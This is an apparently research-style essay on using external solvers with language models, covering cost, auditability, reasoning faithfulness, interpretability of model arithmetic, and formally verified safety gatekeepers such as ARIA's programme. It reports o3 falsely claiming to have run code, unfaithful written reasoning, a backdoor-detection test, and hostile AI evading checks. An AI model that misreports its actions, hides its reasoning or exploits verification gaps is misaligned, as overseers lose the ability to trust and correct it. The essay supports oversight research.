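Suppose writing and testing a program takes 20,000 tokens, while formalising each problem separately takes 500. If we ignore running time, the program becomes cheaper after 40 problems. After a million, the model has used a fiftieth of a token per problem. But the problems have to arrive in a form the program can read, such as rows in a database. If they arrive as emails, a model still has to translate each one.

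In planning, for example, programs called planners search using a heuristic, a rule of thumb that estimates how many actions a situation is from the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristics as short Python programs. For each of eight kinds of problem, a model wrote 25 candidates. The researchers ran them all on 99 training problems, kept the best one and used it on 90 new, generally much larger problems.

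DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld estimates the number of moves needed by adding 1 for each misplaced block that the goal mentions, plus 2 for every block on top of it. The estimate can be too high, but it helps the planner recognise promising situations. A poor heuristic can waste time but can't make the plan invalid.

A simple teaching planner solved 373 of the 720 new problems with R1's heuristics, and 243 with a standard heuristic that experts had designed for all kinds of problems. Fast Downward, which is written in a much faster language, solved 324 with the best of its own standard heuristics. With R1's heuristics, the teaching planner solved more Spanner problems than with the standard heuristic (70 compared with 30), but fewer Floortile problems (4 compared with 10).

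Generating the 25 candidates cost about 77 cents per kind of problem with R1 and 3 cents with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3. Spread over 90 problems, R1's cost is less than a cent per problem, and it would fall further with more use. Testing all 25 candidates on all 99 training problems would take about 206 processor hours if every run used the full five minutes. At 10 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 41 cents, similar to the fee for using R1.

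A program that runs millions of times should also be efficient, and models don't always write efficient code. *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs* (Islam, Jonnala et al., 2025) compared programs by 20 models with good human solutions to 878 programming problems. On average, DeepSeek-V3's programs used 1.17 times as much energy as the human ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's used more than twice as much. In the worst category of problems for any model, the model's programs used about 450 times as much. These models are now old, and the risk is easy to manage because an engineer can measure a program's energy use before deploying it.

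### What a wrong answer costs

Energy is often the smallest part of the total cost. In the AIME example, the solver saves about 298 kilojoules, worth 1.7 cents at the same electricity price. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, preventing one error in every 60,000 answers saves about as much per answer.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses real tax penalties to estimate the cost of errors. The study tested models on 100 invented cases, in each of which the task is to work out how much tax someone owes under nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. In the direct method, the model calculates the tax itself from the law and the case. In the solver method, it translates both into Prolog, a programming language for rules and facts, and a Prolog engine calculates the tax. If the program fails or runs for more than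 10 seconds, the system gives no answer and refers the case to a human expert.

A referral costs $270, the average that Americans spend on filing their taxes. If the system sets the tax too high, the cost is the amount overpaid. If it sets the tax too low, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall is more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true amount.

For someone who owes $20,000, an answer of $21,000 therefore costs $1,000, an answer of $10,000 costs $2,000, and an answer of $18,000 costs nothing. Assigning no cost to the $18,000 answer is too lenient, since the taxpayer would still have filed a wrong return.

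| System | Right | Wrong | Referred | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, with solver | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, with solver | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, with solver and expert-written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

The solver made OpenAI's o3 model more accurate and far cheaper. With GPT-5, it lowered the number of right answers from 76 to 53 but still reduced the average cost. GPT-5 gave 24 wrong answers with the direct method, at an average cost of about $1,250 each, and 13 with the solver, at about $240 each. Most of GPT-5's $123 average cost with the solver came from referrals.

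That comparison is uncertain because a few very expensive mistakes can dominate the average. The margin of error on GPT-5's $299 is plus or minus $288 at 90% confidence, so the true cost of the direct method could be lower than that of the solver.

Some of the benefit also came from declining cases, which doesn't require a solver. DeepSeek-R1 cost $304 per case with the direct method and $250 with the solver. When it calculated the tax directly twice and answered only if the results matched, the cost fell to $94, less than with any method that used the solver without expert-written rules. Weaker models did much worse with a solver. Llama 3.3's programs gave one right answer and 43 wrong ones, at an average cost of about $252,000 per case.

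For the cheapest system, experts had already translated the nine sections of law into Prolog, so GPT-5 only had to translate the facts of each case, using five similar cases as examples. The Prolog version of the law is another program that someone writes once and many people use, and the $16 excludes the cost of writing it. The paper's discussion attributes the $16 result to requiring two matching answers, but its results table attributes it to a single attempt. Requiring a match raised the cost to $29. It sent five more cases to an expert, and the three wrong answers it removed had cost nothing under the formula.

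All these figures leave out the cost of running the models, which was under $1 per question.

### Will cheaper tokens close the gap?

Token prices have fallen so quickly that the cost argument may seem out of date. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%.

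The objection is right for occasional questions, where connecting a solver costs more than it saves. At $0.50 per million tokens, the 10,506 tokens in the AIME example cost about half a cent. If an engineer who earns $500 a day takes one day to connect a solver, the system has to answer about 100,000 such questions before the savings on tokens cover that day's pay.

At larger volumes the objection is weaker, because the solver method also uses tokens. When the token price falls by 90%, the formalisation becomes 90% cheaper too, so the ratio of 21 stays almost the same until the solver's own cost becomes significant. With the illustrative solver, the two methods would use equal energy at about 0.01 joules per token, 92 times less than the batched figure of 0.92. If energy per token fell as fast as Epoch AI estimates that prices fall, it would reach that level in two to three years. If the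 solver needed 0.01 seconds instead of 10, energy per token would have to fall by another factor of 1,000.

Energy doesn't necessarily fall as fast as prices, though. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (*Photons = Tokens*, 2026) point out that better chips, more compact weights, better software and smaller models reduce energy, while competition between companies reduces only the price. Yang and Armour found no clear trend in energy per benchmark point among models released between July 2024 and August 2026, but their sample included few early models, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

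People also tend to use more tokens as models improve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen fast, but much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Written reasoning is one reason they cost more. In Yang and Armour's tests, switching it on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (Jin, Wei and Brooks, 2025) reports a 97-fold increase for one small model on a coding test, mainly because the model wrote many more tokens. If *T* grows as *e* falls, the total can stay the same or rise.

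Price cuts make even less difference where errors are expensive. Each tax question cost less than a dollar to run, so free tokens could not have saved more than that, while GPT-5's wrong answers with the direct method cost more than $1,200 each on average.

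## What an auditor can inspect

When a wrong answer costs a thousand dollars, someone will usually want to know what caused it. Suppose a company's report contains the line 36 + 59 = 85, and an auditor has to find out why the sum is 85 instead of 95. How much the auditor can find out depends on what did the addition.

| What did the addition | See the input? | Rerun the step? | Locate the fault? | Attribute the fault? |
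|---|---|---|---|---|
| External solver | Yes, if the software logged the call | Yes, with the same version and settings | Usually, to the request, the solver or the copying | Usually, though not the reason for a wrong request |
| Written reasoning | Yes, the text up to that point | Often not exactly | To a line of text, which may not be the real cause | To the model, but seldom to a part of it |
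| Learned weights | Only as long lists of numbers | Yes, for someone who has the weights | Rarely, and only with research tools | To the training as a whole |
| Compiled transformer | Yes, the program and its data | Yes | Yes, to one instruction | To the program, its input or the weights |

Attributing a fault here means establishing whose work has to change.

### What a log records

The software that passes requests to a solver can keep a log of every call. Four different mistakes could have produced the 85 in the report, and an auditor can use the log to tell them apart.

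| Log entry | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Request 26 + 59, result 85 | The model misstated the problem |
| Request 36 + 59, result 95 | The model miscopied the result |
| Request 36 + 59, result 85 | The calculator has a bug |
| None | The model answered without the calculator |

To rerun a call, the auditor needs the same version of the program as well as the same request. Engineers therefore pin versions, meaning they record exactly which version ran and keep a copy. Without a pinned version, someone who reran 2*x* + *y* = 4 in cvc5 after TBTL's fix would have got the right answer and been unable to reproduce the error.

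An auditor also needs the solver's settings to reproduce a run. Many solvers make random choices, so the log has to include the seed, the number that determines those choices. A search that finished in 9.9 seconds may miss a 10-second limit on a busier machine, so a limit on the number of search steps is easier to reproduce. Solvers that run on several processors can also behave differently each time, because small differences in timing change when the processors exchange clauses. If the solver stored a certificate, the auditor can check the answer without rerunning the solver.

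The log has to come from the software that runs the tools, because a model's own account of its tool use is unreliable. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no way of running any. In one conversation, it gave a number that wasn't prime and claimed to have confirmed with a program that it was. When the user objected, the model blamed a copying mistake. It also claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. An auditor can catch such false claims by checking a proper log, which would have no entry for the run.

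But a log doesn't show why the model submitted 26 + 59. The model may have misread the page, mixed up two rows of a table or been given the wrong figure. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with this limitation. For a question such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock, one language model writes relevant facts, another translates them into logical form, and a solver draws the conclusion.

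The system got 54.5% of such questions right, compared with 60.6% for a model that simply reasoned in writing. Because the stages are separate, Chen could trace the difference to the translation. For example, one fact might contain "1519" and another "16th century", and the solver couldn't compare them. The language models were small and are now old, but the same diagnosis would work with newer ones.

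Chen accepts that no one can see how the models choose and translate the facts, but doesn't consider this a fundamental problem, because a person's argument can be logical even if no one knows how they remembered the premises. That reply is fair if the auditor only wants to know whether the conclusion follows, but it doesn't help someone who wants to stop the model from submitting 26 + 59 again.

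A complete record can also be too long to understand. Chen built a neural network entirely out of logic gates, and points out that no person could follow a line of reasoning through its 640 gates. A solver's search can have billions of steps. Even if a program has checked a proof as long as the one about Pythagorean triples, the auditor still won't be able to explain it.

Solvers can often report a small set of constraints that already contradict each other. For the workshop with a seven-hour limit, this set would include the rule that machine 1 handles one job at a time but not the same rule for machine 2. The manager would learn that buying another machine 2 wouldn't help.

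### Repeating a model's answer

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Some services let users turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. Even then, the answer often changes between runs.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors keep more digits, but the order of the additions still affects the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and all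 the text after that point may be different.

In 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that other requests no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly.

An outside auditor usually can't make this change, because most companies keep their best models on their own servers. Companies also update and eventually retire their models. Even an exact rerun would establish only that the model gives 85 every time, and the auditor would still have to find out why.

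### Proving which model ran

If a customer suspects that a company answered with a cheaper model than the one it advertised, cryptography can settle the question. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fits only one set of weights and doesn't reveal them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

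A proof that a company's model produced an answer doesn't establish that the answer is right. If the model answers 85 when asked for 36 + 59, the company can validly prove that its model gave that answer, even though the correct sum is 95. A certificate establishes that an answer is right, whichever model it came from. The customer needs the proof to hold the company to its contract and the certificate to rely on the sum.

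Proving which model ran also takes a lot of computation. zkLLM, a research system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Secure chips that sign a record of the program they ran are much faster, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Does the written reasoning show the real steps?

If the model reasoned in writing, the auditor may find a line such as "6 + 9 = 15 and 3 + 5 = 8, so the answer is 85". This looks like a forgotten carry, but it explains the error only if the written reasoning is what researchers call faithful, meaning that the model got its answer that way.

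One common way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, the reasoning should mention it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Such percentages depend heavily on the hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, so a study using only one kind could make it seem almost perfectly faithful or almost completely unfaithful.

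Hint tests measure what a model leaves out, but for arithmetic it is more useful to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and rephrasing it. If an auditor changes "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 14" and the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on that line, though it may instead have corrected the mistake.

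Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needed the writing to get there. A model that can't do a whole calculation in its activations has to keep intermediate results in the text, so the text must contain at least some of the real working. This argument gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing, which they have been doing very quickly.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested one of OpenAI's newest models, without written reasoning, on 37 sets of tasks. It estimates that the length of task Astra completes half the time is between 8 minutes and an hour for a person, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for Astra on mathematics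 alone.

The estimate is rough because the tasks were too easy. Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets, which leaves few tasks that could reveal its limit. But Astra clearly improved a lot on tasks in which each step depends on the last, where models used to need written reasoning most. Some recent models also solve more mathematics problems when the prompt contains meaningless filler before the answer, so extra computation doesn't have to leave readable steps.

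Astra can therefore add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, and if it does write them out, they may have little to do with how it got the answer. For a sum of 1,000 digits, the written steps are much more likely to be the ones it used.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much a model's design allows it to compute without producing anything readable. The measure, which builds on work from Google DeepMind, is the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits this chain if each written token counts as readable. A model that passed activations instead of text from token to token could have a much longer chain. Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose how much of this unreadable computation their designs allow. A call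 to an external solver adds a readable point, because the model has to write its request and read the result.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

If the model wrote nothing, the auditor can inspect only its activations and weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Researchers have still learned a good deal about how models add small numbers.

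*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and finds two sets of calculations that run in parallel.

| Path | What it picks up from the input | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

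The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 85, which is 7 away, and 95, which is 3 away, so the model answers 95. Like many people, it has memorised that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, but it never carries a 1.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Their trace showed the same two parallel paths, so the model had described a correct way to add, but not the one it had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training data, but learn to do arithmetic through a separate process.

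This method could also have produced the 85 in the company's report. If the rough path had given 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85. This simplifies how the network combines the two paths. An auditor who saw only the answer would probably blame a forgotten carry, and the model might well give the same explanation if asked, even though the network never carried a digit. Bie and colleagues sorted models' errors by which digits were wrong, which helps to predict when errors will occur, but the same wrong digit can have different causes inside the network.

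Correcting the fault inside the network might also change other behaviour, such as the dates Claude writes in citations. The component that responds to 6 + 9 was also active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced that component with the one for 9 + 9, Claude wrote 1998.

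Lindsey and colleagues study a model through a more readable substitute, which copies it imperfectly. They tested their explanations by suppressing parts of the real model and observing the effect. However, they get satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so an auditor couldn't count on the method to explain any particular error.

### Rules of thumb or an algorithm?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe the arithmetic of language models quite differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. In Llama 3 8B and three other models, they replaced some activations with those from a different sum to find which parts of the network affected the answer. A small subset of the network accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic.

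Within this subset, the researchers found many simple rules. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more likely as an answer. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but together they favour 158. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to rules like these.

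Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%, on problems where that type of rule applied. The drop was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found no single broken part behind the model's wrong answers, which makes a fault hard to locate. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had expected that it might fail when too few applied. On the problems it got wrong, the rules together gave the correct answer a little less support.

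In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something closer to an algorithm, although two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also in the earlier study. They found that the models represent a number partly by its position on several circles, like the hands of a clock. Take the sum 36 + 59. On a circle with ten positions, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, and moving 6 places on from 9 gives 5, the last digit of the sum. On a circle with 100 positions, moving 36 places on from 59 gives 95.

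In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 construct the position of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Researchers couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two positions, but they suspect it uses trigonometric identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. An auditor who knows this might be able to narrow a fault down to a few layers, but not to a particular step.

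The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 fits both. But the studies disagree about whether the model follows an algorithm at all. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums of numbers below 100 right, and an auditor who asked why it got a particular sum wrong could get different explanations from careful researchers.

A later paper, *The Shape of Addition* (2026), proposes that language models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it, with some noise. This would explain why Bie and colleagues found so many errors in columns that add up to 9 or 10, because those sums are closest to the rounding threshold. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication learned an explicit carry when the numbers were suitably formatted. The paper suggests that large models behave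 differently because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

### Turning a network back into a program

A more ambitious aim is to convert the whole network into code that people can read. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does this for small transformers trained on single tasks. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The method first translates the network into a huge program, then removes everything that hardly affects the output.

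One network had learned to find the most frequent character in a text. Its translation into a program had more than 16 million lines, which the method reduced to three. Those three lines count how often each character occurs and pick the most common one. Other extracted programs copied text, sorted numbers or checked that brackets matched.

The method worked mainly on networks that had learned a general rule. The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They could usually extract a program from networks that still worked on the longer inputs, including for all eight such algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. They couldn't extract one from networks that failed on the longer inputs, so an auditor would get a readable program mostly for the networks that least need an audit.

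Huang and colleagues also count an extraction as successful if the program gives the same output as the network on at least 90% of inputs. This is enough to understand what the network mostly does, but the error under investigation could occur on the remaining inputs. They haven't tried the method on language models, and think it unlikely that a whole language model could be turned into a simple program, although parts of one might be. *Weights to Code* (2026) instead presents a transformer designed to make readable programs easier to extract. This only helps auditors if developers use the new design.

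Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then separately translated the weights back into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. The translation was possible because the network was already a program written as weights, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero.

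Trained networks were much harder to read. One played a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra worked out where the nine holes were and named the game, but wrongly concluded that the player caught moles by stepping on them.

Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra pairs of small language models, having secretly trained one model in each pair to write gibberish after a particular keyword. Astra picked the altered model in all 10 attempts when the bad examples had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they came only at the end. It never found the keyword or worked out what the model would do. The researchers didn't let it run code in this test, so it might have found more with better tools.

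### Auditing a compiled transformer

A compiled transformer's weights are generated from a program, so an auditor doesn't have to recover one from them. The auditor can run the program for 36 + 59 on both the transformer and a conventional interpreter and compare the two records token by token. If they differ at the addition, the fault is in the weights or how someone ran them. If both records contain 85 instead of 95, the program or its input is wrong.

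The record is also faithful in a way that a language model's reasoning may not be, because Percepta's network calculates from the text it has written. If someone changed a stored 36 to 26 in that text, the network would calculate 26 + 59.

Tzamos prefers a record of every step to a tool call, but a conventional interpreter can produce one too. Developers usually don't keep such a record because it is long and they can recreate it by running the program again. Percepta's record is no easier to read. Its Sudoku demonstration could have produced millions of tokens, more than anyone would read to find one wrong step.

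If engineers put such an interpreter inside a language model, learned weights would still determine which program runs and on what numbers. An auditor who found 26 + 59 in the interpreter's record would know only as much about why the model added those numbers as one who found it in a calculator's log.

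## What external solvers can and cannot do for AI safety

The strongest safety case for external solvers depends on engineers placing them as checkers between an AI system and the outside world. A solver in that position can block a dangerous action before it happens, while an auditor can only investigate a fault afterward.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want people to act on a powerful AI's output only if it comes with a formal proof that the action is safe. The AI may write the proof but not the proof checker. Even a very capable AI can't prove a false statement, so people can rely on the proof without trusting the AI, as long as the checker has no bug that the AI could exploit. They cite a checker for the Metamath language that is only 300 lines of Python.

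One proposal is to build checks into infrastructure so that it operates only when given a safety proof. Someone who wanted to release an engineered virus might need a biochemical design program, a DNA synthesis machine and drones, and would have to get past the checks on all of them.

Tegmark and Omohundro also call this the only path to controllable AI. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be a way to violate the safety rule, and a hostile AI may find it. The argument holds for a formal model of the computer. But people may fail to find an existing proof, or the proof may be too long to check, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

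*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI can remain a black box.

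This design also helps people who don't trust each other. Regulators and the public can read a safety specification and object to it, which they can't do with a network's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties. Countries ratified several of those treaties partly because each side could verify what the others were doing.

### One command to a power grid

Suppose an AI controller runs part of a power grid. A town gets its power from a local generator and two lines that can each carry 100 megawatts. The controller proposes switching off line 2 for an hour so a crew can repair it.

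| Part | In this example | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Demand will be 80 to 95 megawatts, the generator will supply 0 to 20, and line 1 will carry the rest | The proof may not hold for the real grid |
| Safety specification | Line 1 must never carry more than 100 megawatts | A command may pass the check and still cause harm |
| Verifier | A solver and a proof checker | A command that breaks the specification may pass |

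The solver searches for a case that the world model allows but the specification forbids. If *d* is the demand and *g* is the generator's output, such a case must satisfy 80 ≤ *d* ≤ 95, 0 ≤ *g* ≤ 20 and *d* − *g* > 100. None exists, because *d* is at most 95 and *g* is at least 0, so the load on line 1, *d* − *g*, is at most 95 megawatts. The solver reports "unsatisfiable" and supplies this argument as a certificate. The proof checker confirms the certificate, and the command goes through.

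Now suppose the controller proposes the same repair for the evening, when demand could reach 110 megawatts. The solver finds a counterexample in which demand is 105 megawatts, the generator fails, and line 1 has to carry all 105. The system rejects the command and leaves both lines on.

A real grid has far too many combinations of demand and equipment failures for an engineer to check by hand. The solver is useful because it can rule out an unsafe outcome in all of them. It doesn't forecast the demand or determine what counts as safe.

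Blocking an action isn't always enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that no one can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They therefore add a monitor, which compares the world model with what is happening, and a simpler backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. On the grid, the monitor would detect demand rising above 95 megawatts, and the backup might then reconnect line 2.

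### Blocking plans that break a rule

A checker can also enforce a few written rules without a detailed model of the world. Fan and colleagues tested this with SafePilot, a system that checked each plan from the language model Qwen3-14B and sent faulty ones back for another attempt. The test covered four kinds of simulated robot task, with 50 problems of each kind. One rule barred robots from working in the same narrow room at the same time.

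| Problems with a valid plan | Before training | Before training, with checker | After training | After training, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 2% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| Transporting cars by ferry | 0% | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 2% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Tightening nuts in a safe order | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Before training, 46% of the model's plans for carrying objects broke a safety rule. A sound checker would stop all of those plans from reaching a robot. But on the ferry and nut problems, the untrained model never found a valid plan even with the checker's help, so the checker would have kept the robot safe but left it with no plan to carry out.

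After training, the model still broke a safety rule in one plan out of 200 when it worked without the checker, and in eight out of 200 when the same problems were written in ordinary language instead of PDDL. A checker is therefore still useful for a well-trained model, but someone has to write its rules in a formal language.

### Harms that no one can write down

Suppose demand rises unexpectedly while the crew is repairing line 2, and the backup controller reconnects the line. The load on line 1 stays below 100 megawatts, as the specification requires, but the crew could die. An engineer could add a rule that a line must have no power while people are working on it. The backup would then need another response, such as cutting off some customers.

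That harm is easy to specify once someone has thought of it, but others are much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on a great many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would avoid some of these problems, but enforcing it would require finding out what the chatbot believes.

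Engineers could instead use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, such as the number of complaints. But a system optimised to minimise complaints might favour advice whose bad effects take years to appear. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. That is fair, but it doesn't make the statement easier to write. Their suggestion to start with rules that people can already write is more convincing, such as requiring that no one can log in to a computer without valid credentials or that AI chips work only in certain places. Specifying the behaviour of a whole system instead of its parts can also help. Engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian even if they can't formally define what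 it means to recognise one correctly.

Dickson doubts that such rules can cover the most serious threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating the whole human body over several years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and the body has about 36 trillion cells.

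A commenter on Dickson's post objected that the proposals involve much narrower checks, such as preventing a DNA synthesis machine from making certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this kind of check and a broader one. Checking sequences against a list of pathogens is feasible but won't catch a new one. The broader proposal is an AI that verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below a limit. Without a far better understanding of biology, this system would have to reject almost everything unfamiliar, including useful research.

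Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. One argument is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, like SAT. NP-completeness alone doesn't rule out useful checks, since SAT solvers handle many very large formulas. The lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle, because a solver can't start without one.

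### When the world differs from the model

Even with the right specification, the world model may be wrong. Suppose line 1 can carry 100 megawatts on most days but only 90 in a heatwave. The proof that it will carry at most 95 is still valid, but the line may overheat.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could guarantee that the code was free of certain kinds of bugs, but not that every transistor would work or that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

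Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models can be wrong and include this in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a controller that is safe in the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

A grid controller that issues one command an hour issues 8,760 a year. The formula guarantees only a 42% chance of a year without a violation if *ε* is one in 10,000, and a 99.1% chance if *ε* is one in a million. The true chance may be higher, since not every error in the model leads to harm. Establishing a rate of one in a million by observation alone would take about three million hours without an error, or more than 340 years on a single grid.

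One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply isn't very convincing. The AI's knowledge might exist only in its weights, in a form that no solver can use. A hostile AI also needs only one plan that works, whereas the safety model has to cover every plan it might try.

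A stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. An engineer reading the grid model could ask whether the 100-megawatt limit applies in a heatwave.

People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a range of possible behaviours and requiring the action to be safe for all of them. The grid model treats demand this way. A wider range makes the guarantee more reliable but blocks more useful actions. If the model always allowed for a demand of 110 megawatts, the crew could never repair line 2.

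Dickson's critique applies most strongly to promises that an AI will never cause physical harm. It applies less strongly to a limit on the probability of harm, which the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likewise supports formal verification as one of several approaches but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

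The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that tries to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical advisor. Nora Ammann has taken over as director.

ARIA's original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. According to the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

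ARIA has also cancelled part of the work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme no longer needed to develop specialised AI for its tools, because general models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to the tools themselves, which people and AI agents will use to write and check formal models. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects are continuing.

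ARIA's programme now puts cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for the programme's first cybersecurity track, in which teams build and verify security-critical components. A second track funds teams to attack such systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

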